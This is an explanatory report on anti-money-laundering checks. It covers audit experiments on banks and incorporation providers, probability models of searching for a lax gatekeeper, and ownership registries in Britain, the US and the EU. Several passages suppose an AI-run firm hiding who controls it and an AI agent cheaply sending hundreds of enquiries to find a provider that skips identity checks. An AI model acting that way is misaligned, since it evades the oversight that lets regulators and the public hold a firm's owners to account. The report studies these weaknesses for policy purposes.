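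The team formed real companies this time instead of inventing consultants, because lying to a bank in writing can be fraud. Research assistants wrote to the banks on the companies' behalf, using their own names. One of the three researchers was the beneficial owner, and the emails described his own consulting and research as the business. The banks did not know they were being studied. The team had hoped to test offering banks extra money to skip identification, as it had with incorporation providers, but dropped the idea because some countries' banking laws forbid such offers.

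The team used a dozen companies, each with a place of incorporation that signalled its risk. Australia and New Zealand were the low-risk baseline. Other companies came from Britain, Delaware, California and two tax havens, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles. Papua New Guinea and Bangladesh represented corruption risk, and Pakistan represented terrorist-financing risk. In Pakistan the team formed a trust but was still waiting for its company two years later, and it disclosed this to the banks that received the Pakistan email.

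The basic email introduced a consultancy that wanted an account in the local currency to send and receive international transfers. It gave the company's recent business as more than $500,000, $3 million or $30 million, with the figure chosen at random. It then asked what an account would cost, how long it would take to open and what documents the bank would need.

The team added up to five messages to this text. One cited the international rule on identifying owners, one mentioned penalties for breaking it, one expressed a wish to follow global norms, and one noted that the country's own central bank enforced the rule. The fifth said the owner would not reveal his identity because secrecy was of the utmost importance. The team assigned each message independently, which made 32 possible combinations, and left half of the emails without any.

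Two assistants sorted each exchange into four outcomes: no reply, a refusal, a compliant offer or a non-compliant offer. An offer was compliant if the bank wanted proof of the beneficial owner's identity, usually a passport copy, or wanted to establish it in person. If the bank asked for a passport without saying whose, the researchers wrote back to find out. An offer was non-compliant if the bank still had not asked for the owner's identification after repeated prompting, even if it wanted the assistant's identification.

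### What the banks answered

Banks replied to 3,532 of the emails, or 22.7 percent. Most of the non-replies probably had nothing to do with risk. Before the experiment, the team had sent the same banks a harmless question about whether they served international customers and could later add card payments, and about 75 percent did not answer. Research assistants then telephoned 95 of the silent banks during local office hours and failed to get through to more than three quarters of them. Of the banks they reached, one had dismissed the employee who received the original emails, and a few, in Papua New Guinea, Switzerland and Austria, said they could not open accounts internationally or had to verify customers in person.

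Comsure's *Banks failing to comply with FINACIAL CRIME LAWS inc Sanctions lists* (2022), which reposts a report from *The Guardian*, gives the best available figure for banks willing to go ahead without the owner's identification. It puts non-compliance at one bank in 30, or one in ten among those that replied. Both ratios can be right only if a third of the banks replied, but the reply rate was 22.7 percent. The newspaper may have counted banks, each of which had three chances to reply, instead of emails, or it may have included some intermediaries. If one in 30 is right for emails, about 15 percent of the banks' replies were non-compliant. If one in ten is right for replies, the rate per approach was 2.3 percent. In both cases, a large majority of the banks that replied refused the customer or asked who the owner was.

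According to Findley and colleagues, about a third of the bank responses that required identity documents did not specify that the documents had to be the owner's. These banks stated or implied that they would accept the identity documents of the person writing the emails. For an AI-run firm, that person could be an employee or a hired agent with no say in what the firm does.

### Did riskier customers get a different answer?

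The table shows which outcomes changed by a statistically significant amount, according to the 2021 draft. The team compared each message with emails that lacked it, and each place of incorporation with Australia and New Zealand.

| What the email signalled | No reply | Refusal | Asked for owner's identification | Would proceed without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner insists on secrecy | Up (weak evidence) | Up | Down | Down |
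| Terrorist financing (Pakistan) | Up | Up | Down | Down |
| Tax haven | Up | No change | Down | No change |
| Corruption (Papua New Guinea, Bangladesh) | Up | No change | No change | No change |
| Britain or United States | Up | No change | No change | No change |
| Rule, norms, penalties or central bank | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Larger turnover | No change | No change | No change | No change |

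Banks ignored companies from Britain more often than companies from New Zealand, although the team regarded Britain as low-risk. So caution about corruption can't fully explain why banks ignored the Bangladeshi company more often.

The team has softened its descriptions of these results. The 2021 draft called banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". The journal article, *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024), reports in its summary that banks differentiated only marginally, if at all, between high-risk and low-risk customers. The abstract for the team's *Replication Data for: Banking Bad?* calls banks moderately responsive to risk but not to reward, with small effects. This last description fits the table best, because banks reacted to the two strongest risk signals, mostly by turning the customer away, and showed no extra interest in the customer with $30 million.

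The small effects were still a surprise. When the team showed the design to 116 scholars of international political economy and asked them to predict the results, the scholars expected many more differences between customers, and much larger ones, than the study found.

FATF requires a bank to identify the beneficial owner of every company, whatever its risk, so a bank that demanded the owner's passport from all twelve companies would have complied perfectly while showing no sensitivity to risk. The team expected high-risk customers to face more demands for identification, and took the lack of any increase as a sign that the risk-based approach had failed. But extra scrutiny of a risky customer consists largely of further steps, such as asking where the money came from or getting a senior manager's approval, and the four outcome codes do not record those.

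Banks were also right to refuse the secretive customer, since they knew from the email that the owner would not identify himself. More worryingly, the corruption profile made no difference to refusals or to the number of banks willing to proceed without identification. But the profile may have looked less suspicious than the team intended, because the consultancy's possible lines of business included development assistance, and a development consultancy in Papua New Guinea is not unusual.

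Findley and colleagues attribute the results to what they call organisational scripts. A bank writes manuals, checklists and email templates so that thousands of employees will treat customers alike, and a clerk who works from a checklist has little room to weigh one customer's risk against another's. Many of the replies were indeed generic. Findley and colleagues quote a similar complaint from FATF's executive secretary, David Lewis, who in 2019 described banks' preventive measures as too often "a tick-box process".

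The explanation is plausible, but the experiment supports it less well than the team suggests. It implies that small intermediaries with few written procedures should have reacted to risk more than banks did, but they reacted less. The terrorism signal made them more likely to ignore the email but had no significant effect on refusals or demands for identification. An ordinary calculation of costs and benefits explains this better, because a provider that regulators rarely punish has little reason to care who the customer is. But it doesn't easily explain why banks showed no extra interest in richer customers.

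Findley and colleagues also changed their predictions. In the 2020 design paper, they expected scripts to make banks refuse companies from corrupt countries more often. By 2021, they were treating banks' indifference to most countries as evidence for scripts. However, they correctly predicted all four effects of both the secrecy message and the terrorism profile.

### Banks and providers on the same measure

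The fairest comparison uses the team's tests of incorporation providers from the same years. By October 2021 the team had sent providers 18,710 emails. About 5,400 asked for a shell company, and the rest, as part of the bank study, asked for help with a corporate account. Findley and colleagues give results for the company requests and for all the emails together, so subtracting the first from the second gives a rough result for the account requests. The result is a range because the paper's text and table disagree about the combined non-compliance rate, which is 4 percent in one and 7.3 percent in the other.

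| Who was asked for what | Replied | Non-compliant, per approach | Non-compliant, per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers, for a company | 38% | 10% | 26% |
| Providers, for an account | 27–29% | 2–6% | 8–22% |
| Banks, for an account | 23% | 2–3% | 10–15% |

Per email, providers were at least three times as likely to agree to set up a company without identifying the owner as banks were to agree to open an account on the same terms. This supports the usual view that banks are the stronger checkpoint. But when customers asked providers for an account, the providers may have been almost as strict as the banks. Perhaps the type of request matters as much as the type of business. A provider that arranges an account knows that a bank will want documents, so it has a reason to ask for them at the start.

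Differences in method weaken the comparison further, some making banks look laxer and others making them look stricter. The bank study counted a reply as non-compliant if it asked only for the representative's passport. Providers in the shell-company test could not fail in that way because the customer wrote on his own behalf, so banks look worse than they would under the same coding. But the would-be buyers of shell companies all asked for confidentiality, while most emails to banks did not and came from an existing company. An honest-looking enquiry may have drawn more careful answers, or at least fewer from people who prefer secretive clients. The bank study also gave banks credit for requiring a visit in person.

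The SWIFT list does not cover every business that moves money. In *Guilty by Association?*, Nielson, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied money-transfer firms, a market they estimated at about $1 trillion a year. FATF lets countries require less information from these firms for transfers of up to $1,000 or €1,000, which need the names of the sender and the recipient and a number that identifies the accounts or the transaction. A result for banks may therefore be a poor guide to businesses that handle many small payments.

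### What happens after the first email

A bank's email describes what the bank will ask for, but no account has been opened yet. The employee who answers may know less about the rules than the compliance department that approves the application. Some banks that seemed willing to proceed without identification would surely have demanded it later. Conversely, a bank that asks for the owner's passport may later accept a stand-in's.

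The 2020 design also included plans to open real accounts at some of the banks and send money between them. A former white-collar crime investigator would visit banks and incorporation providers in seven financial centres, following randomly assigned scripts. These visits would test the stage at which banks have the most opportunity to ask questions. The results reported for the 5,000 banks come from the emails.

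Older evidence suggests that banks' checks do not always make up for weak checks at incorporation. In 2011 Britain's Financial Services Authority, then the country's bank regulator, examined how banks handled high money-laundering risks. As Findley and colleagues recount, a third of the banks had not established who really owned corporate accounts, even where the risk was very high. More than half had failed to carry out the required extra checks on high-risk customers, and some excused this by saying the customers were "very nice". British rules have tightened since that review.

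**A test in the Bahamas**, commissioned by the country's central bank and reported in Evaluasi's *Bahamas Shadow Shopping* (2023), shows how much can happen after a first email. Between December 2022 and January 2023, the same three researchers wrote to all 50 of the internationally active banks and trust companies that the central bank supervises. The 238 emails came from 19 real people, many of them graduate students, who asked about a personal account for business expenses or a family trust. They said they wanted to save tax "without raising any red flags", and some of the later emails stressed secrecy more.

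None of the 33 replies offered to proceed without proper checks. That is a good result, but the replies came from only 16 institutions, since the other 34 never answered. If 2 percent of such replies were non-compliant, a sample of 33 would still contain none about half the time. Evaluasi also counted silence and abandoned conversations as compliance. Only about 5 percent of the emails led to a direct reference to the rules on identifying customers.

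Thirteen of the replies asked for a meeting or a call. One firm wanted to talk before discussing documents and sent a list only after several rounds of emails. The list included a passport, a second identity document, proof of address, a bank reference and evidence of where the money came from. The researchers dropped the conversation when a firm insisted on a meeting, so they stopped just as some of these firms were about to examine the customer. Evaluasi acknowledges another gap, that a bank might behave differently with a rich customer it already knows.

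Email tests also cannot assess **account monitoring**, banks' clearest advantage over incorporation providers. A provider may hear from a company only once a year, when a fee is due. A bank sees each payment and can ask questions or close the account if the payments do not fit the business the company described. Monitoring could expose a company that lied on its application. It is less likely to reveal who controls a company that described its business truthfully, because an AI-run firm that sells software will have payments like any other software firm's.

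### When gatekeepers did notice the customer

A later experiment used a risk that a provider could discover by looking up a name. In *Testing the Effectiveness of Targeted Financial Sanctions on Russia*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2022) impersonated Russian officials barred from the financial system. According to UT Austin's *Sanctions Against Russians Twice as Effective Since Ukraine Invasion* (2023), the team sent about 5,000 emails to law firms and other incorporation providers, asking for shell companies and international business accounts. In some emails the team used the names of officials first sanctioned in 2012, and in others it posed as ordinary customers. It sent one round before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and another after.

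Before the invasion, the sanctioned officials got favourable answers almost as easily as low-risk customers did. Comsure puts the non-compliance rate in the sanctions test at one in 20 approaches, or one in six replies. After the invasion, providers became far less likely to answer the sanctioned names. The change was about as large in countries without such sanctions laws as in countries with them, so the team concluded that the war rather than the law had caused it.

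These emails went to providers, so they do not show whether banks would have recognised the names. They do show that gatekeepers can react strongly to a danger in the news, even though a company's country of incorporation barely affected responses in the bank experiment. Some providers also offered to help the supposed Russian clients hide their identity from banks. A bank that relies on a company's papers may therefore be relying on documents that a provider prepared to mislead it.

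## How hard is it to find one gatekeeper that does not ask?

About one in ten emails to incorporation providers, and two or three in every hundred to banks, brought an offer of service without the owner's identification. Those rates are for a single enquiry, and an applicant can send more. Someone who wants to hide the owner of an AI-run firm needs only one provider and one bank that do not ask for identification.

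### The dodgy shopping count

Findley and colleagues measure this with a "dodgy shopping count", the average number of providers a customer must approach before one offers a company without asking for any identity document. They divide one by the share of approaches that lead to such an offer, so a share of 5 percent gives a count of 20. A low count means that anonymous companies are easy to find. The measure favors the industry because it treats providers that don't reply as if they had followed the rule.

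The count was 12 for the international sample and 10.9 for the American one. Within the international sample, it was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Findley and colleagues used these data again in 2022 and reported a count of around 10 for OECD countries. That is higher than the earlier 7.8 for rich countries, probably because they included the large American sample.

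The customer's story made less difference than the provider's location:

| Email | Count, international sample | Count, American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| Cites the FATF rule | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Cites penalties (FATF abroad, the tax authority in the US) | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| Offers to pay extra | 16.6 | |
| Suggests corruption | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Suggests terrorist financing | 18.5 | 17.4 |

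Internationally, a customer who looked like a financier of terrorism had to send seven more emails on average. In the 2020 and 2021 repeat, the global count fell only slightly, from 11 to 10.

The counts for single countries should be read with more care. In the eight countries where no provider offered an anonymous company, calculating the count would have meant dividing one by zero, so the team simply set it at 100.

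### From one enquiry to many

Let *p* be the chance that one approach succeeds, and suppose for now that it is the same every time. Let *E* be the expected number of approaches up to and including the first success. The applicant always makes a first approach. With chance 1 − *p* it fails, and the applicant then needs *E* more on average. So *E* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*E*, which gives *E* = 1/*p*. The chance that *n* approaches all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

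The values below are illustrations, although the first row is close to what the experiments found for providers.

| Chance per approach | Average approaches needed | Chance of success within 20 | Approaches for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 88% | 44 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 64% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 18% | 459 |

Even in an industry with a 99 percent compliance rate, as in the bottom row, an applicant willing to send 459 emails would almost certainly get through. Most searches would also be shorter than the average suggests. At a chance of 0.10, the average is ten approaches, but more than half of applicants would succeed by their seventh, because a few unlucky applicants pull the average up.

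Findley and colleagues make the same argument about their own results in their paper on Russian sanctions. They point out that emails are free, so even if 94 percent of firms follow the rule, a day of emailing may turn up several that will not. At that rate, a hundred emails would bring six offers on average, and the chance of getting none would be about one in 500.

### A company first, then a bank

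An anonymous company usually needs a bank account as well. Suppose the chance of not being asked for identification is 0.10 at each provider and 0.02 at each bank. An applicant who has obtained a company keeps it while trying one bank after another, so the expected total is 10 approaches to providers plus 50 to banks, or 60. Multiplying the two chances gives 0.002, or an expected 500 attempts, which would be right if each attempt paired one provider with one bank and both had to agree.

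The total search is the sum of the approaches needed at each stage, so the stricter stage accounts for most of it. If banks became twice as strict, the applicant would need 50 more approaches, compared with 10 more if providers did. This is a reason to care more about banks than about providers, at least where a firm can't operate without a bank.

The difficulty of the two checks would come much closer to multiplying if a company refused by one bank were refused by all the others. The applicant would then need a new company after each refusal, and 50 companies on average. That would take 500 approaches to providers and 50 to banks. The applicant would also pay 50 sets of fees, and Findley and colleagues put the price of a shell company at a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Linking gatekeepers in this way could therefore make the search about nine times as long, even if none of them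 became stricter.

### When a refusal ends the search

A stronger link would record refusals against the applicant. Suppose each approach has a chance *p* of success and a chance *q* of producing a report that stops the applicant for good. Otherwise nothing happens and the applicant tries again. Approaches where nothing happens only delay the outcome, so the chance of success before a report is *p*/(*p* + *q*). If *p* is 0.10 and *q* is 0.30, the applicant has a 25 percent chance of success, and the search lasts 2.5 approaches on average.

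Stricter checks without reports have a much weaker effect. Cutting *p* from 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the search from 10 approaches to 20, but everyone who keeps going still succeeds in the end. Leaving *p* at 0.10 and adding a 0.10 chance of a decisive report permanently stops half of all applicants. Each measure works better when combined with the other. With *q* at 0.30, halving *p* from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the applicant's eventual chance of success from 25 to 14 percent.

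In the experiments, *q* looks close to zero. Findley and colleagues say a few providers threatened to report the enquiry to the police. But the 21 invented consultants sent roughly 340 emails each, and despite hundreds of refusals they collected 616 offers that required no identification. The law provides for suspicious-activity reports, but gatekeepers send them to a government office, and the next provider the applicant contacts may not know about them.

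Raising *q* is harder than it looks from the formula, partly because a gatekeeper that turns someone away early has little to report. It may have only a name and an email address, and in the shell-company experiment the names were made up. A report can end a search only if it can be linked to a real person, which requires some of the identification the applicant was trying to avoid giving. It also has to take effect before another gatekeeper opens the account, or get the account closed afterward.

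Sharing refusals among providers could also hurt honest customers. Providers turn people away when they are too busy or don't serve foreigners, as well as when they are suspicious. They refused 11.1 percent of the placebo emails in the international sample. At that rate, a customer who wrote to five providers would have a 44 percent chance of at least one refusal. A system that shared refusals without the reasons for them would shut out many ordinary firms. To avoid this, it would have to share the reason for each refusal and give people a way to correct mistakes, which would take time and money.

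### Where the simple model goes wrong

The formula gives every approach the same chance of success, but providers differ. This hardly matters to an applicant who picks new providers at random from a large pool, because each pick still has the average chance. It matters a great deal to an applicant who must stay in one country. Suppose the success rate is 0.20 in half of all countries and zero in the other half. The worldwide average is then 0.10, so someone free to incorporate anywhere needs at most about ten approaches on average. Someone confined to one country needs about five if the country is lenient and will never succeed if it is strict. Strict countries can therefore keep out people who have to incorporate or bank there, but they do little to stop people who can go elsewhere.

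Real applicants probably don't search at random either. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) studied suspicious-activity reports by American banks, using shale-gas growth in unrelated states as an outside shock. Banks with more exposure to that growth generated fewer reports, and the volume of reports predicted later violations. The researchers took this as a sign that lax banks and criminal customers tend to end up together. The evidence is indirect, but if they are right, people with something to hide need to approach fewer gatekeepers than the dodgy shopping count suggests.

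**Correlated refusals**, by contrast, make success less likely. If every gatekeeper reacts to the same feature of a customer, a customer refused by one is more likely to be refused by the next. Suppose half of applicants have a 0.20 chance of success with each gatekeeper and the other half have none. The average chance is again 0.10, so the formula predicts that 88 percent will succeed within 20 approaches. Only 49 percent would, because half of applicants would never succeed however many gatekeepers they approached.

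The sanctions experiment is the best test of how far this happens in practice, because it used names that any provider could look up. In countries with the relevant sanctions laws, the rates before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine imply that it took about 24 emails on average to get one offer to go ahead without identifying the owner, for sanctioned officials and ordinary customers alike. After the invasion, it took about 14 emails for ordinary customers and 30 for the sanctioned names, so a sanctioned name made the search roughly twice as long but not impossible. The figure of 30 is based on only 19 offers in 579 emails and could easily be off by a fair amount. Among the firms that replied to the sanctioned names, about one in five was still willing to go ahead without identifying the owner.

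In their book on the shell-company experiment, Findley and colleagues suspect one possible reason, a "collusion effect" in which providers inclined to follow the rules stop answering as a customer looks riskier, while the others keep replying. That would explain why the corruption email drew more silence than the placebo and yet had almost the same count. The experiment could not confirm this, because it could not observe how the same provider would have answered both customers at the same moment. Still, a rise in refusals may not mean that the search has become harder.

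The model also leaves out checks made after the first offer, because the experiments measured offers made by email. If half of the willing banks asked for the owner's passport at a later stage, the rate for banks in the earlier example would fall from 0.02 to 0.01, and the expected total number of approaches would rise from 60 to 110.

Even after a firm opens an account, **account monitoring** can lead the bank to close it. Say a bank has a 5 percent chance each month of closing an account whose owner it can't identify. The account would last 20 months on average, and replacing it would take another 50 approaches, or two and a half for each month of operation. A firm could manage that many enquiries, but if it had customers and suppliers, the weeks in which it could not be paid or pay anyone would do more harm. A criminal using an account for a single transfer would not have that problem,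 so monitoring may put more pressure on an AI-run firm with a real business than on the money launderers it was designed to catch.

### What cheap enquiries change

If each approach costs *c*, a search costs *c*/*p* on average, plus the fees for the company and the account. If writing an enquiry, reading the answer and following it up takes $5 of somebody's time, the 60 approaches in the earlier example would cost $300, no more than a cheap shell company. An AI agent that did the same work for five cents an enquiry would reduce this to $3. The saving would hardly change anyone's plans, because the search was already affordable.

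The saving matters more where gatekeepers are strict. If the chance of success is 0.01 at each provider and 0.001 at each bank, the applicant needs 1,100 approaches on average. Making them by hand costs $5,500 and takes weeks of tedious correspondence, which is enough to put off some people. At five cents each, they cost $55. Cheap agents would weaken this deterrent, and regulators who had worked for years to raise compliance from 90 to 99 percent would find that the improvement deterred fewer people than they expected.

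The agent's low price does not make a provider more willing to skip the passport, a report less likely to stop the applicant, or a bank less likely to close the account. The cost of an enquiry also does not appear in *p*/(*p* + *q*), the applicant's chance of success. Where reports are tied to a real person and take effect in time, an applicant with a 0.10 chance of success and a 0.30 chance of being stopped at each enquiry succeeds a quarter of the time. A budget for a thousand more emails would not help, because the search usually ends after two or three.

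## Do ownership registries reveal the people behind companies?

A beneficial-ownership registry is a government database of the people who own or control companies. Most countries have only one, and every company formed there has to file with it, so an applicant can't switch registries the way they can try another gatekeeper after being turned away. If the registry's entries were complete and true, it would matter much less that one provider in ten does not ask for a passport, although an owner could still form the company in a country with a weaker registry.

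### How a registry differs from a gatekeeper's check

Gatekeepers keep what they learn about their own customers in private files, while a registry collects in one place a statement from every company the law covers. Someone can therefore search the registry for a person and find every company connected with them, which no single bank could do from its own files.

A searcher can also follow a chain of companies. Suppose that Alder Ltd and its two holding companies are all British. Alder's public entry would list Birch Holdings and Cedar Holdings. Birch's entry would list Ana and Ben, and Cedar's would list Chloe and David, because each of the four holds more than 25 percent of their holding company. Three searches would identify all four founders, more than an American or European bank would have recorded. If Cedar were in a country without a comparable register, Alder would have to report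 Chloe, Cedar's majority owner, in Cedar's place, but not David.

On the other hand, registry officials never meet the applicant and see none of the company's payments. They work from what the company tells them, so the value of a registry depends on who must file, who verifies the filings and who may look at them. Governments have chosen very differently:

| Registry | Who must file | Who verifies | Who may look |
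|---|---|---|---|
| UK companies, 2016 to 2025 | Most UK companies | Nobody at first; officials could query filings from 2024 | Anyone |
| UK companies, since November 2025 | Most UK companies | The registry or an authorised provider checks identities | Anyone |
| Overseas owners of UK property, since 2022 | Foreign companies and similar bodies that hold land | A UK-regulated professional | Anyone, except for details of trusts |
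| US companies, as first set up in 2024 | Most companies, apart from large or regulated ones | No routine check | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
| US companies, since March 2025 | Some foreign companies, for non-American owners only | No routine check | Authorities, and banks with the customer's consent |
| EU countries, under the 2024 rules | Companies and many trusts | The registry, with gatekeepers reporting discrepancies | Authorities, gatekeepers and people with a "legitimate interest" |

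Weaknesses in these choices compound. If 90 percent of companies file and 80 percent of the filings name the right people, looking up a random company will reveal the right people 72 percent of the time. Investigators will probably find them less often, because they look up suspicious companies, whose owners have the most reason not to file or to name the wrong people.

### Britain: from unchecked filings to verified identities

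Britain's register opened in 2016. Companies had to name their "people with significant control" (PSCs), the British term for beneficial owners, and anyone could read the entries for free. Companies House, the national company registry, had almost no power to reject a properly completed form, and the people named on the form did not have to prove who they were.

Global Witness, the group that sent an investigator to the New York lawyers, analysed the register with volunteer data scientists and published the results in *The Companies We Keep* (2018). They found about 4,000 owners whose listed age was under two, and five people listed as controlling more than 6,000 companies between them. Some of the infants were probably typing errors, since it is easy to enter the current year instead of a year of birth. The method also catches only entries that look odd, so a false owner with an ordinary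 name and a believable birthday would have passed. The analysis therefore shows that nobody was checking the entries, but not how many companies were hiding someone. Outsiders could find these errors only because the whole register was open to them, which is a good practical argument for public access.

From March 2024, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 let Companies House question and reject filings that looked wrong. Identity verification became compulsory on 18 November 2025. According to Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026), directors must verify their identities before a company can be formed, but people with significant control (PSCs) have until 14 days after incorporation. A company can therefore exist for two weeks before the person who controls it has proved who they are.

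People verify their identity through the government's online service, GOV.UK One Login, or through an authorised corporate service provider, usually an incorporation provider or accountant registered to do these checks. The second route returns part of the verification work to a trade that did badly in the audit studies, although at the time of those studies nobody was asking British providers to vouch for customers to the registry.

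Directors already in office had to verify their identity when their company's annual confirmation statement fell due in the 12 months to 17 November 2026. *Millions of directors still unverified* (Geary, 2026) reported that 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of people with significant control had done so by the end of June. Directors were only slightly behind schedule, because companies file their statements throughout the year and about 60 percent of the transition period had passed.

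Most companies did comply in the end. On 11 November, 88.1 percent had met the requirements linked to their statement, and another 11.4 percent were on a route towards compliance or enforcement, according to Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*. A week later, Companies House put the share of live companies at around 90 percent and the number of verified appointments at more than 12 million. (Someone who is a director of five companies holds five appointments.)

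That is fast for a register of more than five million companies, but roughly half a million are still outstanding. Many are probably dormant or belong to people who ignore their post. The group should also include most companies set up under an invented name, because an invented director can't verify an identity. The people behind such a company must abandon it, get a forged identity through the check, or find a real person to stand in.

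Enforcement has only just begun. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions on 17 September, and Young's *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions* (2026) reported that the City of London court fined three directors. Three fines won't deter the owners of half a million companies, but Companies House has also imposed its own penalties. It expects every company to have complied, or to be on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. It postponed its next wave of identity checks to finish this one, according to Knights' *Companies House extends the deadline for compulsory ID checks*. It also plans to put a note on the public register wherever someone has missed the legal deadline. The note could matter more than the fines, since any bank could see it when the company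 applied for an account.

The checks have improved the data, leading to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details and exposing 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control (PSCs). Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026) explains that verification is meant to keep fake and stolen identities off the register. It isn't designed to find companies that named the wrong person altogether, and neither figure counts them. The same guidance defines control broadly enough to include a relative who no longer runs the family business but still approves its major decisions. The register depends on the company to report such a role.

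### The United States: a registry without American companies

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act over President Trump's veto, and it became law on 1 January 2021. The Act required companies to report their owners to FinCEN for a database closed to the public. According to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*, the requirement took effect on 1 January 2024 and covered tens of millions of new and existing companies. FinCEN ended it for U.S. companies 14 months later.

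Businesses had challenged the Act in court, and two federal judges in Texas issued orders that stopped it nationwide. The Supreme Court suspended one of these orders in January 2025. The other judge suspended his own order on 18 February, which brought the reporting duty back into force. On 2 March the Treasury announced that it would not enforce the Act against American citizens or companies. FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), an interim rule issued later that month, formally exempted them.

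A final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *FinCEN Permanently Nixes Beneficial Ownership Reporting* (Bramwell, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the requirement a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners". He also said that ending it would not compromise national security. He has a point about the burden, because nearly all the companies that had to file were honest. But each report was short, requiring mainly an owner's name, birth date, address and identity document, and a registry cannot be limited to dishonest companies.

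The remaining reporting duty applies only to companies formed abroad that have registered to do business in an American state, and they report only their non-American owners. A foreign company owned entirely by Americans files a report about itself but names none of its owners. According to *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (Nguyen, 2026), an Oregon Department of Justice press release, 99.9 percent of businesses are now exempt.

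The Act itself has done well in court. In December 2025 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that Congress could pass it under its authority over interstate commerce, and that on its face it does not violate the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Texas Top Cop Shop (2026), the retailer behind one of the Texas cases, argued in its Supreme Court petition that the law burdened more than 30 million companies merely because they exist. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear either that case or the Eleventh Circuit one, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. The appeals ruling therefore stands, and the obstacle to an American registry is now the Treasury's policy.

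On 27 October the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn both rules, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. The Act allows the Treasury to exempt a class of companies whose reports would not be useful, but the states argue that exempting nearly every company Congress meant to cover amounts to rewriting the law. The exemption applies until a court decides. If the states win, American companies may have to report again.

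The states also want to save the data already collected. FinCEN said in August that it would delete what Americans had reported, and Sidley notes that it is unclear whether it has started. *FinCEN reduced access to beneficial ownership information* (Cohn, 2026) reports that federal agencies had lost some of their access even earlier. Deletion would do more lasting damage than the exemption. A later government could restore the duty to report, but it would have to collect millions of reports again, and nobody would be left to file for companies that had dissolved in the meantime.

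State law has not filled the gap. New York's LLC Transparency Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires some limited liability companies, a common type of American company, to report their owners to the state. The law borrows its definitions from the federal Act, so the Treasury's exemption for American companies narrowed it too. State legislators passed a bill to give the law its own definitions, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. Only limited liability companies formed outside the United States and registered to do business in New York now have to report.

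### The European Union: a dispute over who may look

European countries kept their registries but argued about who should be able to read them. In 2018 the EU ordered member states to open company-ownership data to the public. Anyone could see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, along with the size and type of their stake.

On 22 November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that public-access requirement in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. One of the two challengers, a company director, said that publication would expose him and his family to fraud, blackmail and kidnapping. The court agreed that fighting money laundering is a good enough reason to collect ownership data, and that public access might help. But it found that public access seriously interferes with the rights to private life and data protection,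 because an unlimited number of strangers could learn about a person's wealth and investments, and the person could do little about misuse once they had copied the data.

Lawmakers had opened the registries to everyone partly because "legitimate interest", the earlier test for access, was hard to define. The judges answered that this difficulty did not justify dropping the test. They added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have a legitimate interest. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were among the countries that quickly closed their registries to the public.

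The privacy argument is strongest for ordinary owners, who make up nearly all the entries. But if outsiders must first name a suspicious company and justify their request, they can't do the kind of work Global Witness did in Britain, such as searching a whole register for infants and people with a thousand companies. Errors that anyone could have spotted may then remain.

The EU's 2024 anti-money-laundering directive presumes that journalists, campaigners and academics have a legitimate interest in ownership records if their work concerns money laundering or terrorist financing. It also extends access to people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid a link with those crimes. A registry normally has 12 working days to decide on a request, and successful applicants can use their access for three years. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put these access rules into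 national law. The directive also requires registries to verify what companies file, and member states must put that duty into national law by July 2027.

All of these grounds for access concern financial crime. If an AI-run firm sells somebody a defective product and doesn't answer complaints, the buyer has no reason to suspect money laundering, and so may have no right to look up the owner. The authorities could still do so, but the buyer would have to persuade them to, or go to court.

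### What a register of overseas property owners left out

Britain has a second register, for foreign companies and similar bodies that hold land, and researchers have measured how much it reveals. Parliament created it in March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, promising to make anonymous foreign owners reveal who they were. They had until 31 January 2023 to register. Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2024) examined the 19,790 overseas entities on the register the morning after the deadline, which held more than 56,000 properties in England and Wales. It recommended, among other things, that Companies House watch for owners who were really nominees.

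*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) matched the register with government land records as of 1 August 2023. Overseas entities held 152,000 properties in England and Wales. For 109,000 of them, or 71 percent, essential information about the beneficial owners was missing or not public. The table shows where the gaps were. They overlap, so the numbers do not add up to 109,000.

| Problem | Properties affected |
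|---|---|
| No matching entry for the owner on the register | 15,000 |
| Entry names no beneficial owner | 11,000 |
| Entry names people with control, but nobody who benefits | 7,300 |
| Owner is part of a trust structure | At least 69,000 |
| Owner is part of an unincorporated partnership | At least 2,400 |
| Entry names a company as a beneficial owner | 69,000 |

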